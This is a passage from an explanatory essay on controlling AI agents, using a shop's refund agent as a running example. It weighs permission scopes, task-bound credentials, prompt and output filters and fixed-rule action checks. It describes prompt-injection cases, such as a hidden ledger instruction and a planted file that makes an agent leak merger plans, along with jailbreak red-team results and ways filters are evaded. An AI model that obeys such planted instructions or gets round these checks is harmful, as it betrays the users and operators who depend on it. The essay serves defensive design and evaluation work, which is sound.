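One reply is to make the permission as specific as the action. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field to OAuth for requests that a scope can't express, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The field holds structured data whose format each service defines. For the shop it might be:

```json
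"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "locations": ["https://payments.shop.example/mcp"],
    "order": 1182,
    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "80.00" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server shows these details to Dana for approval and attaches them to the token it issues. The payment service can then refuse a request for $800 or for order 1183. It must also record that the agent has used the permission, or the agent could present the same token ten times.

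The harness fills in the details, though, and a misled agent may cause it to request $800 in the first place, which Dana then has to notice. She also has to approve every refund separately, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Sharma and colleagues object that this amounts to confirming every step, and expect users to respond by turning on automatic approval.

The standard also leaves practical work to each service. An authorization server must refuse details of a type it doesn't recognize, which is a safe default, but Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general method for deciding whether one set of details is broader than another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by a bank employee, proposes a way for client programs to look up the formats a service accepts. Client programs currently have to learn these formats by private arrangement.

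### Tying the permission to a task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the user approves the task once and each service works out which calls the task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase receives the text of the task, and a language model translates it once into a formula for the call Chase should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

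The check compares the call with the formula and uses no model. On the researchers' own benchmark, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that changed an argument, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. These results assume that the user states the task unambiguously and reviews it carefully, and that each service has a model that translates it correctly. PAuth also suits someone spending their own money better than it suits the shop, where the customer writes the request and the shop pays. A customer who asks for $800 has stated a clear task, but the shop never approved it.

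Other designs tie the credential to the task or keep it away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes AIP, which uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific calls, and MiniScope, in which a separate custodian holds the credential and checks the grant before carrying out the operation. Microsoft's single-use handles for Azure SRE Agent work similarly.

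In 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published a broader design in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. The paper proposes checking every action against the task and what the agent has already done during it, without carrying permission over from one action to the next.

The organization writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system combines the template with the permissions of the person who started it and the policies of whoever owns the data. The agent gets at most the permissions that all three allow, and it can't raise that limit while it works. Its credential expires when the task ends, if not sooner. A stolen credential is useless without a cryptographic key that the harness keeps from the model.

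A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes permissions as the task proceeds. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. The agent may also open a support case with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness closes access to the processor and its support desk, and gives the model the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Later the agent reads a ledger entry in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the full account history to the processor in a support case. The agent tries to comply, and the harness blocks the request even though the original permission covered support cases. The summary goes out on a fixed form with no space for free text.

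Under Cloudflare's design, an agent that needs more access has to wait for somebody to authorize a new task, whereas MCP's practice is to add scopes. Some legitimate work will fail, and Silverlock expects broad restrictions to block harmless actions until administrators refine their templates. The evidence for the design is thin so far, since the example is hypothetical and the proposal includes no trial results. Cloudflare also sells the kind of network control the proposal calls for.

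The shop could have a template for damaged goods that lets the agent read the order on the customer's ticket and refund it once, up to its price. The system would have to take the order number from the ticketing software, because the agent could supply the wrong one. The $800 refund and the refund on order 1183 would then both fail. A second refund on the same ticket would also fail if the shop's policy removed the refund permission after the first. But the accumulated record covers only one task. A fraudster who opens ten tickets starts ten tasks, each with a new record, so the shop would need a separate rule that counts refunds across them.

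At this point API gating has become action authorization, because the decision depends on the action's arguments, while the credential only establishes who is asking and for which task. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorization rules don't cover individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce those limits. Even the proof that accompanies a protected token covers only the type of request and the address, not the amount. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request before the check and then send exactly the request that was approved.

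The change weakens one of the original arguments for gating. A payment service can check a token without trusting the agent's harness, but it normally can't find out what the user asked for. Cloudflare's design puts much of the decision in the harness, which has access to the task, so a service that deals with strangers' agents would have to trust software it doesn't control. PAuth keeps the decision at the service, but the service has to receive the user's task and run a model.

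Neither design settles what to do when several people share an agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice may read revenue figures but Bob may not. The agent summarizes a discussion using a source only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. If the answer draws on that source, it leaks the figures, but restricting the agent to what both people may read makes it much less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't believe anyone can yet build a complete solution. The service that holds the figures can't prevent the leak by checking Alice's request correctly, because the figures reach Bob through the agent's reply.

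## The case for inspecting prompts and outputs

When the agent's reply gives Bob figures that only Alice may read, the reply itself does the damage. So does a chatbot's reply that explains how to make a chemical weapon, repeats another customer's card number, or falsely tells a customer that a named employee stole from the till. None of these replies makes a payment or changes a file, so a sandbox or a token check has no action to block. People who favour output filtering conclude that something has to check the text before anybody receives it.

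Weapons advice is the clearest case. The user acts on the text somewhere the AI company has no control, so the company's last chance to intervene is while the model is still writing. Email is less clear, because the agent sends it with a tool call, which action authorization could stop. But if the authorization check examines the body of the email to decide, it is also inspecting text.

### Three places to inspect text

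A filter on the user's prompt runs before the model produces anything. It can reject an obviously bad request using little compute, but it has to classify the request without access to the model's answer.

A filter on tool results runs after the harness executes a tool and before the model receives the output. It is mainly meant to catch prompt injection.

An output filter examines the text the model wrote. It's the natural place to catch a leaked card number, which is legitimate in the order service and harmful only in a reply to the wrong customer. But most chat products display a reply as the model generates it, so the filter must either judge partial text or hold back the whole reply until it's finished.

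### How a filter decides

Pattern matching is the oldest method. Most payment cards have 16 digits, the last of which is a checksum calculated from the others, so a short program can find card numbers in a reply and mask them. The program is fast and always gives the same answer for the same text. However, one in ten arbitrary 16-digit strings passes the checksum, so the program would also mask some parcel tracking numbers. It would also miss a card number spelled out in words. Pattern matching can't detect defamation, because a false accusation of theft can have the same wording as a true one.

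A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples to score text for harmfulness. The operator chooses the score at which to block text. A classifier detects reworded harmful text much better than pattern matching does, but its makers can't predict every decision.

Alternatively, the operator can give a general language model the text and a written policy, and have it judge whether the text breaks the policy. The operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph, but has to pay for a second model to process everything. Claude Code uses a model this way to judge tool calls, though that is intent evaluation rather than filtering.

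A probe works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over an API doesn't have.

Companies often combine methods. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mention in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to identify high-risk topics such as biology and runs a more compute-intensive check only on those. They work at Anthropic, and their paper describes the system used there.

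### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built this system to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the name comes from the "constitution" the company writes, a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules let Claude help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains classifiers on them.

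The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Checking prompts and replies separately also left it vulnerable to attacks, found by testers, in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own.

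Such attacks have a drawback for the attacker because they make the model's answers worse. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggested that someone could find an attack that did less damage to the answers.

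The newer system therefore considers both sides of the conversation together:

1. A probe scores every conversation while Claude is processing it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two results, as 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.
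4. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

The probe is a simple formula. For each token, a word or piece of a word, it calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

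Two adjustments made the probe accurate enough to use. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, and use a running average in operation, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They also weighted training toward the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each label applied to a whole conversation, and a conversation that ends in weapons advice may open with small talk. Ordinary training would have penalized the probe for treating the small talk as harmless.

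The paper compares four versions. Costs are for the safeguards alone, with the older design set at 100.

| Version | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
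| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

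The cost saving is large and convincing, and Anthropic puts the final version's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The security improvement is harder to establish from such small counts. In 198,000 attempts, testers would have found about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities at the third version's rate and about 3.7 at the oldest design's rate, so luck could explain much of the difference. The versions also protected different Claude models. No single attack in the bounty programme answered all eight questions against the third version, but expert testers outside the programme found one that did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

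The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original system. But the older design, as rebuilt for the paper, refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't come from the new architecture.

### Choosing how much to block

A low refusal rate is partly the developer's choice. Anthropic accepted a higher rate for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because the model was much better at hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure for queries, but users clearly met the filters far more often.

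Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the policy as a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. At launch, the margin covered almost every biology question. A weaker model usually answers flagged requests instead of the system refusing them, which softens the effect but makes the main model harder to test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

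Anthropic has since tightened its cybersecurity filter and loosened its biology filter. After Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. For biology, it rewrote the constitution to spell out permitted uses and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has strong filters in both fields.

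### A warning instead of a block

Claude Code's injection probe lets the agent read suspicious tool results, but adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. A developer can therefore still get a summary of an article about prompt injection, even though the article is full of sample attacks.

The agent can still ignore the warning, and some attacks succeed anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, which trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Injection probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%. Against a stronger attacker, the share fell from 56.87% to 12.80%.

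The probes made less difference against an attacker who can keep trying. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom get to practise on their exact target, and they risk detection each time they try. That argument is fair for a stranger who sends one email, but less so for a fraudster who can open a new ticket at the shop every day.

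In the same tests, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter seems to have exposed users to a different danger. In the harder test, the filter sent about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through a response from that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, so the choice of model may not fully explain the result. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

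### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the shop's agent receives 10,000 tool results in a month, and 10 of them contain planted instructions. A filter catches 95% of the malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The filter catches about 9.5 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are right. This is because attacks are rare, not because the filter is bad. Harmless results outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless results produces many more flags than catching 95% of the malicious ones.

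Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 10, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about half the flags would be correct.

If the filter blocks what it flags, the shop loses about 100 legitimate results a month. If it sends them to Dana, she has to read 11 or 12 for every real attack, and she may well start approving them without looking, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests. A warning is less disruptive because the agent can keep working. This is a good argument for Anthropic's design, although its account of auto mode gives no false-alarm rate for the probe.

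A second check can also remove false alarms. Suppose it examines only the 109 flagged results and keeps the flag on 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 9 attacks and 5 false alarms remain, so roughly 64% of the final flags are correct. However, the shop now misses about one attack a month instead of one every two months.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag the same harmless phrases, the second will clear few of the first's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked better than either alone. In Anthropic's traffic, the combined check cleared more than 99% of the conversations the probe had escalated.

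### Words and effects

A filter checks text, and the same text can accompany very different effects. For example, the agent writes "refund issued" after both a correct refund on order 1182 and an unwanted one on order 1183. A classifier could not tell these replies apart however much it was trained on them, because the difference is in the shop's records and in what the customer asked for. The money has also already been sent by the time the agent writes the reply.

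Even when the text itself is the danger, its meaning can depend on who wants it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and one of the middle groups includes breaking into systems and gaining wider access once inside. Criminals do this, but so do professional testers who have the owner's permission. The company distinguishes them by who is doing the work and under what authorization. A request doesn't reliably contain that information, so Fable's filters block the whole group. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations with a legitimate need to apply for Mythos, the same model with looser filters, so in effect API gating settles the question of authorization that the text of a request leaves open.

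Messages that are harmless individually can also add up to something harmful. When Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, four sessions ended with a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A weaker model supplied critical parts each time. Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the requests Fable 5.1 had answered, so there was no single message the filter should have stopped.

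Determined attackers have got past many published filters, and Anthropic itself thinks it's probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Supporters reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect if other checks come after it. In Gray Swan's harder test, 1,000 attempts would have hijacked the agent about 569 times without the probes and 128 times with them. A later check on the agent's actions would have far fewer bad proposals to catch, and its errors would do less damage. Anthropic reports a test of this arrangement in a web browser, where 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards, and none succeeded with both the probes and a classifier that judges tool calls. The attacks were developed against an older model, so they weren't tailored to these defences, and the result doesn't show how much the probes and the classifier each contributed.

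The reply is strongest for attacks that arrive as text. If a planted instruction in a customer's email would have caused the $800 refund, a filter that catches the email may prevent the refund from being proposed. But a misplaced decimal point or an unrequested refund on order 1183 can begin with an ordinary email that contains nothing for a filter to flag.

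## The case for checking each action against fixed rules

An unwanted refund can begin with a harmless email, but no money moves until the agent makes a tool call with an order number and an amount. Advocates of fixed-rule authorization check the action at that point. The agent may propose anything, but nothing runs unless a written policy permits that exact action.

In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) complains that agents have "passwords but no permission slips", and describes an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100 per transaction. The agent's credential is valid and the sandbox allows the connection, so the charge goes through unless something compares the amount with the limit. That comparison doesn't depend on why the agent made the request, and the wording of an email can't change its result. Uchibeke has a commercial interest in this argument, as the founder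 of a company that runs such a check and a public contest to defeat it.

### The decision function

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, reduces the idea to a function with three inputs:

*d* = *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*), where *d* is permit, defer or deny

*A* is the proposed action with its arguments, *P* is the policy in force, and *S* is the state of the system, such as how much the agent has refunded today. The action runs if and only if the result is permit. A deferred action waits until something changes, usually until a person approves it.

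The same three inputs always give the same result, but the same refund can get a different result later, because an earlier refund may have used up the day's allowance and so changed *S*. When Dana approves a deferred refund, the system adds her approval to *S* and runs the function again. The refund can still fail if the shop has lowered its refund limit in the meantime.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when the check breaks down. Suppose the shop's policy server crashes. If the harness fails open, the agent goes on issuing refunds with no limit. If it fails closed, customers wait until somebody repairs the server. Fatmi requires the harness to fail closed for crashes, timeouts and missing policies, so an attacker who disables the check can stop refunds but can't obtain one. The drawback is that the shop depends on one more piece of software to do business. Errico forbids any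 mode that skips the policy. Uchibeke lets operators choose to fail open during development or a migration if the log records it.

### The Passport's algorithm

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a published specification for this kind of check. The passport is a signed file that identifies the agent and lists its capabilities, such as issuing refunds, and its limits. A separate policy pack contains the rules for each capability. Before every tool call, the harness pauses at a hook, where it hands control to other code that runs a 15-line algorithm.

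| Lines | Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the passport active? | Deny |
| 3–4 | Does the passport list this capability? | Deny |
| 5–7 | Is there a policy pack for the capability? | Deny |
| 8–9 | Has someone verified the agent's owner as thoroughly as the pack requires? | Deny |
| 10–12 | Is the call free of everything the pack's rules prohibit? | Deny, with the code of the rule it broke |
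| 13–14 | May the agent act without a person's approval? | Escalate to a person |
| 15 | No checks remain | Allow |

Each outcome also produces a signed record. The "escalate" outcome corresponds to Fatmi's "defer", but the reference software doesn't implement escalation yet, so a team that wants approvals has to build them into its own application.

Lines 10 to 12 contain the business rules. Suppose the shop's refund tool lets the agent choose which card receives the money, and the shop wants to limit refunds to $100 and to the original payer. A pack in the Passport's general format might be:

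```json
{
  "policy_id": "shop.refund.v1",
  "required_context": {
    "required": ["order", "amount_usd", "refund_to", "paid_by"]
  },
  "rules": [
    { "condition": "amount_usd > limits.max_refund",
      "deny_code": "shop.over_limit" },
    { "condition": "refund_to NOT IN paid_by",
      "deny_code": "shop.wrong_payee" }
  ],
  "min_assurance": "L3"
}
```

The agent's passport sets `max_refund` to 100. The harness has to fill in `paid_by` from the order record, because an agent misled about the recipient could also supply the wrong original payer.

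An $80 refund to the card that paid for order 1182 breaks neither rule, so the algorithm reaches line 15 and allows it. An $800 refund breaks the first rule, and an $80 refund to a different card breaks the second. The harness can pass the denial code back to the model, which can then tell the customer why the refund was denied or correct its mistake.

However, a $95 refund on the $80 order goes through because nobody wrote a rule about the purchase price. The passport lists what the agent may do, so if the shop forgets to list a capability, the agent can't use it. The pack lists what is prohibited within a capability, so a call goes through if the shop forgot to write the rule against it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions for this reason.

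The Passport's rules can only compare values and test whether an item is on a list. They can't loop or consult outside data, so the check always finishes, and a typical pack has only three to eight rules. But this also means each call is checked on its own. Uchibeke's sample passport includes a daily spending cap, but the published algorithm doesn't keep a running total to compare with it, so ten $80 refunds to one account would all pass. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem, and a draft of the next version keeps totals for each agent.

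### One standard form for many wordings

A fixed rule can also miss an action that goes by another name. If the policy restricts `deploy`, an agent framework that names the same operation `release` might avoid the restriction without anyone intending it. Faramesh therefore converts every proposal to a standard form before applying the policy.

In Fatmi's example, one agent writes a sentence asking to deploy the payments service to production. Another makes a structured call to `deploy`, with the service `payments` and the environment `prod`. A third asks to `release` the target `payments` to `production`. All three become:

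```json
{
  "blast_radius": "environment",
  "operation": "deploy",
  "parameters": { "environment": "production" },
  "resource": "payments"
}
```

The blast radius classifies how much the action could affect. The software produces this form by discarding the model's explanation, renaming the fields, replacing synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary, filling in defaults and sorting the result. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Identical text always has the same hash, and in practice any change produces a different one, so the three requests share a hash and a deployment to a test environment has another.

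The hash also prevents an agent from changing an action after approval. When Faramesh permits an action, it issues a signed permit tied to the hash, and the tool refuses any call without a matching permit, so an agent can't get approval for $80 and then send $800. By default each permit works only once, which would stop a second identical refund on order 1182. When Fatmi sent a million duplicate requests through 64 parallel workers, none ran twice. Refunds on ten different orders would have different hashes, so the shop would also need a spending ceiling, which Faramesh's policies can take from *S*.

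Conditions can change between an action's approval and its execution, even if the action stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a single-use grant that the system checks again at the moment of use, in case the evidence has expired or the policy has changed. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The test ran on a small prototype for money transfers, which the paper doesn't present as ready for production.

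The standard form depends on consistent vocabulary. If one team uses "release" for publishing a note about a new version, the conversion will apply the deployment rule to the wrong action. The plain English sentence is even harder to convert because something has to interpret it first. If a language model does that, the same sentence may not always produce the same form, so the guarantee of identical answers applies only after the model has produced the form.

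### Why arbitrary code resists this treatment

A refund call has a few named fields whose meanings the shop defines, but when the agent calls `run_code`, the argument is a whole program. To treat programs like refund calls, the software would have to give any two programs with the same effects the same standard form, which no method can do for all programs.

No checker can always determine whether two programs have the same effects. Suppose one could. For any program *Q* with no outside effects, we can write a second program that runs *Q* and then refunds $80. The second program has the same effect as a plain $80 refund exactly when *Q* finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

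The shop could still use partial methods, such as permitting only a short list of commands, or refusing any script that its software can't analyse, which would also mean refusing many harmless scripts. Matching the text of a command is simpler but less precise. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a tool that allows, denies or asks the user about each action an agent takes on a developer's own machine. The tool made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests. In the other, the agent tried to delete one temporary folder, and the tool should have asked the user. Instead it applied a rule against erasing the whole disk, because the two commands begin with the same characters.

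That mistake only blocked a legitimate step. Text matching can also allow a deletion that the rule was meant to block, because a programmer can write the same deletion in many ways and the rule's author can't list them all.

### Rules about history and origin

Many real policies depend on what happened earlier, such as whether a supervisor gave approval or where the agent got a piece of data. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, a system built to enforce such policies. PCAS takes an existing agent and a written set of rules, and produces a version of the agent in which a reference monitor checks every action.

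PCAS records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each point to whatever it may have influenced. When the agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have led to it. Two rules are enough to define this history:

1. *b* depends on *a* if an arrow runs from *a* to *b*.
2. *c* depends on *a* if *c* depends on *b* and an arrow runs from *a* to *b*.

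The second rule applies repeatedly, so it covers chains of any length. If a hostile email leads to a summary, the summary to a plan, and the plan to an outgoing message, the message depends on the email even if they have no words in common. The policy language comes from Datalog, a logic language that can express such chains and still guarantees that every check finishes. An action runs only if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, so an action that no rule covers can't run. As with the Passport, though, if someone forgets to write a prohibition, the action it would have blocked can still run when a broader rule allows it.

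One PCAS rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted source and sensitive data. Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, using a file with a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only protection was a warning in the prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With the rule in place, it sent them in none, and it still emailed a legitimate report to a colleague every time.

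In the shop, a rule like this could stop the agent from collecting customers' addresses and emailing them out, which scopes alone couldn't prevent. But it would also block much ordinary work. The agent starts most jobs by reading an untrusted email from a customer and then opening an order that contains personal data, so the rule would stop it from replying to the customer. The shop would need an exception for messages to the person who placed the order. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a coarser method that keeps one record for the whole session and can revoke the session when the agent breaks a rule. This method is simpler, but one sensitive file can restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

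PCAS also has a rule that refunds must go to the original payer. When the agent looks up an order, the system records the payment method from the order service's reply and denies any later refund to a different one. There is no payment method on record before the lookup, so the agent must look up the order before it can issue a refund.

### From 48% to 93%

Palumbo and colleagues compared PCAS with putting the policy in the prompt on six customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. They ran each task five times with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 90 runs per method. The agents under PCAS received no policy text, only an explanation whenever the system blocked an action. They passed 84 runs (93%), while agents with the policy in their prompt passed 43 (48%). No action that broke the written rules ran under PCAS.

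Palumbo and colleagues call these percentages policy compliance, but a run passed only if the agent also completed the task correctly. The six failures under PCAS were errors that no rule covered, such as leaving a passenger off a booking. The researchers also chose tasks likely to provoke violations, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday customer service.

Two cancellation tasks account for 28 of the 41 extra passes. In both, a customer tries to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept, then rewords the reason or keeps pressing. Agents with only a prompt passed 2 of 30 runs, and agents under PCAS passed all 30. The rule is fixed, but it relies on a helper program to extract the customer's reason from the conversation. If the helper misread the reason, the rule would give the wrong answer.

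PCAS may also have made one task harder. GPT-5.2 booked flights correctly in four of five runs without PCAS and two of five with it. The failures were reasoning errors, and five runs are too few to show whether the blocked actions contributed to them. Across all tasks, runs took about 20% longer with PCAS, mainly because agents retried after a denial. The runs cost about 3% less on average, because the prompt no longer included a policy of roughly 2,000 words.

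### Where to put the check

A correct decision function doesn't help if the agent can call a tool without going through it. Wu and colleagues state that their design can't guarantee that every call goes through the function, because that depends on how someone installs the system. Uchibeke likewise assumes that the harness always calls the hook.

Errico's AARM specification compares four enforcement points. One of them uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel.

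| Enforcement point | What it can examine | What it misses | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway, a relay between the agent and its tool servers | Tool calls and their arguments | Shell commands, local files and direct web requests | The network settings that send all tool traffic through the relay |
| Code library inside the agent's software | Tool calls, the user's request and the conversation | Tools that someone connected without the library | The developers who connected the tools, and the software running the agent |
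| Kernel monitor | Requests for files, connections and new processes | The purpose of a request, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The kernel, and the arrangement that keeps the agent on a monitored machine |
| Vendor hook inside a hosted agent | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor withholds | The vendor, to call the hook before every action and wait for the answer |

All four also depend on the people who write the policy and on the system that stores it.

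The code library has the most information, which matters because AARM also compares actions with the user's request. But the library runs inside the agent's own software, so a bug or a careless shortcut can bypass it. The kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it would detect only an encrypted connection to the payment service and couldn't distinguish an $80 refund from an $800 one. Errico therefore doesn't accept it as sufficient on its own and recommends it as a backstop.

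The Passport uses hooks in agent software such as Claude Code and LangChain, so it resembles the code library. AgentWall works as a gateway for the tools it relays. With a hosted agent such as ChatGPT, the shop controls neither the network nor the code, so it needs the vendor to provide a hook. If the vendor offers none, the shop can put a check in front of its own refund service, but that check won't cover the agent's other tools.

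### After an approved program starts

Suppose the agent calls `run_code` to execute a script named `tidy_orders.py`. The hook receives the command, finds a rule that permits Python scripts in the working folder, and allows it. The script can then open files, contact other computers and start more programs. None of these steps is a tool call, so the hook doesn't run again.

Reading the script first helps only partly, because the script may download or generate more code while it runs, and no check can predict the effects of every program. The hook therefore depends on a sandbox to limit what the script does once it starts. The shop's sandbox profile already blocks scripts from reaching the payment service, so every refund has to go through the refund tool, where the hook checks it.

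Credentials can provide a second barrier. Fatmi suggests that the system issue a credential only after it permits an action, and limit the credential to that action. A script that reached the payment service without permission would then have no credential to present.

Some systems try to apply the rules to the programs an agent launches. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces policies for coding agents at the operating system level, and its tests cover both steps the agent takes directly and steps that happen through another program. This could catch more indirect violations of rules about files and processes, but a business rule such as a refund limit is hard to express at that level.

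### How long the check takes

The Passport's cloud service takes a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. About 20 of these go to looking up the passport, 15 to evaluating the policy, 10 to signing the decision and 8 to handling the web request. The total excludes network time between the customer's machine and the service. Uchibeke's local version needs no network but takes a median of 174 milliseconds, because it has to launch a separate Python process.

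Faramesh takes a median of 2.24 milliseconds to check an action, measured on one Apple M1 computer with 256 policies, and 95% of its decisions take less than 10 milliseconds. AgentWall averages about 0.2 milliseconds. The tests used different rules and machines, so they don't show which product is faster, but they suggest that evaluating a fixed rule takes very little time and that the surrounding software causes most of the delay.

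For a task with 300 tool calls, the checks would add about 16 seconds plus network travel time with the Passport's cloud service, 52 seconds with its local version, and less than a second with Faramesh. Uchibeke notes that the tools themselves often take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds per call. A deferred action can take far longer because it waits for a person.

### Who writes the rules

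The usual objection to fixed rules is that somebody has to write them and keep them up to date. The shop must translate its refund policy into exact conditions, then revise them whenever it adds a tool, changes a price limit or starts selling in another currency. A mistake that permits too much may go unnoticed for months.

Ready-made rules reduce the work of writing them. Uchibeke has published 21 policy packs for actions such as refunds, file changes and messages, although each business still has to choose its own limits. A model can also help write rules. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues turn a company's policy documents into code before the agent goes into service, and the code then checks each tool call. Palumbo and colleagues used Claude Code to help write their PCAS rules and reviewed the results by hand.

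Using a model to draft a rule is less risky than using one to make each decision, because a person can read and test the draft before it takes effect. But reviewers are better at finding a wrong rule than a missing one. Palumbo and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that a set of rules covers the whole policy.

Faramesh has two features that help with maintenance. In shadow mode, it records what a policy would have decided without enforcing it, so the shop could try a new refund rule for a week and count the legitimate refunds it would have blocked. Faramesh can also apply a new policy to past actions without running the agent again. Both methods test the policy only on actions that agents have already proposed, so they may not reveal how the policy handles a new kind of mistake.

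The objection applies to the other controls too, since sandboxes need lists of paths and hosts, and API gating needs scopes. A business with human cashiers has usually decided how much they may refund, and to whom. The advocates' case is strong for rules like these, because most of the thinking is already done.

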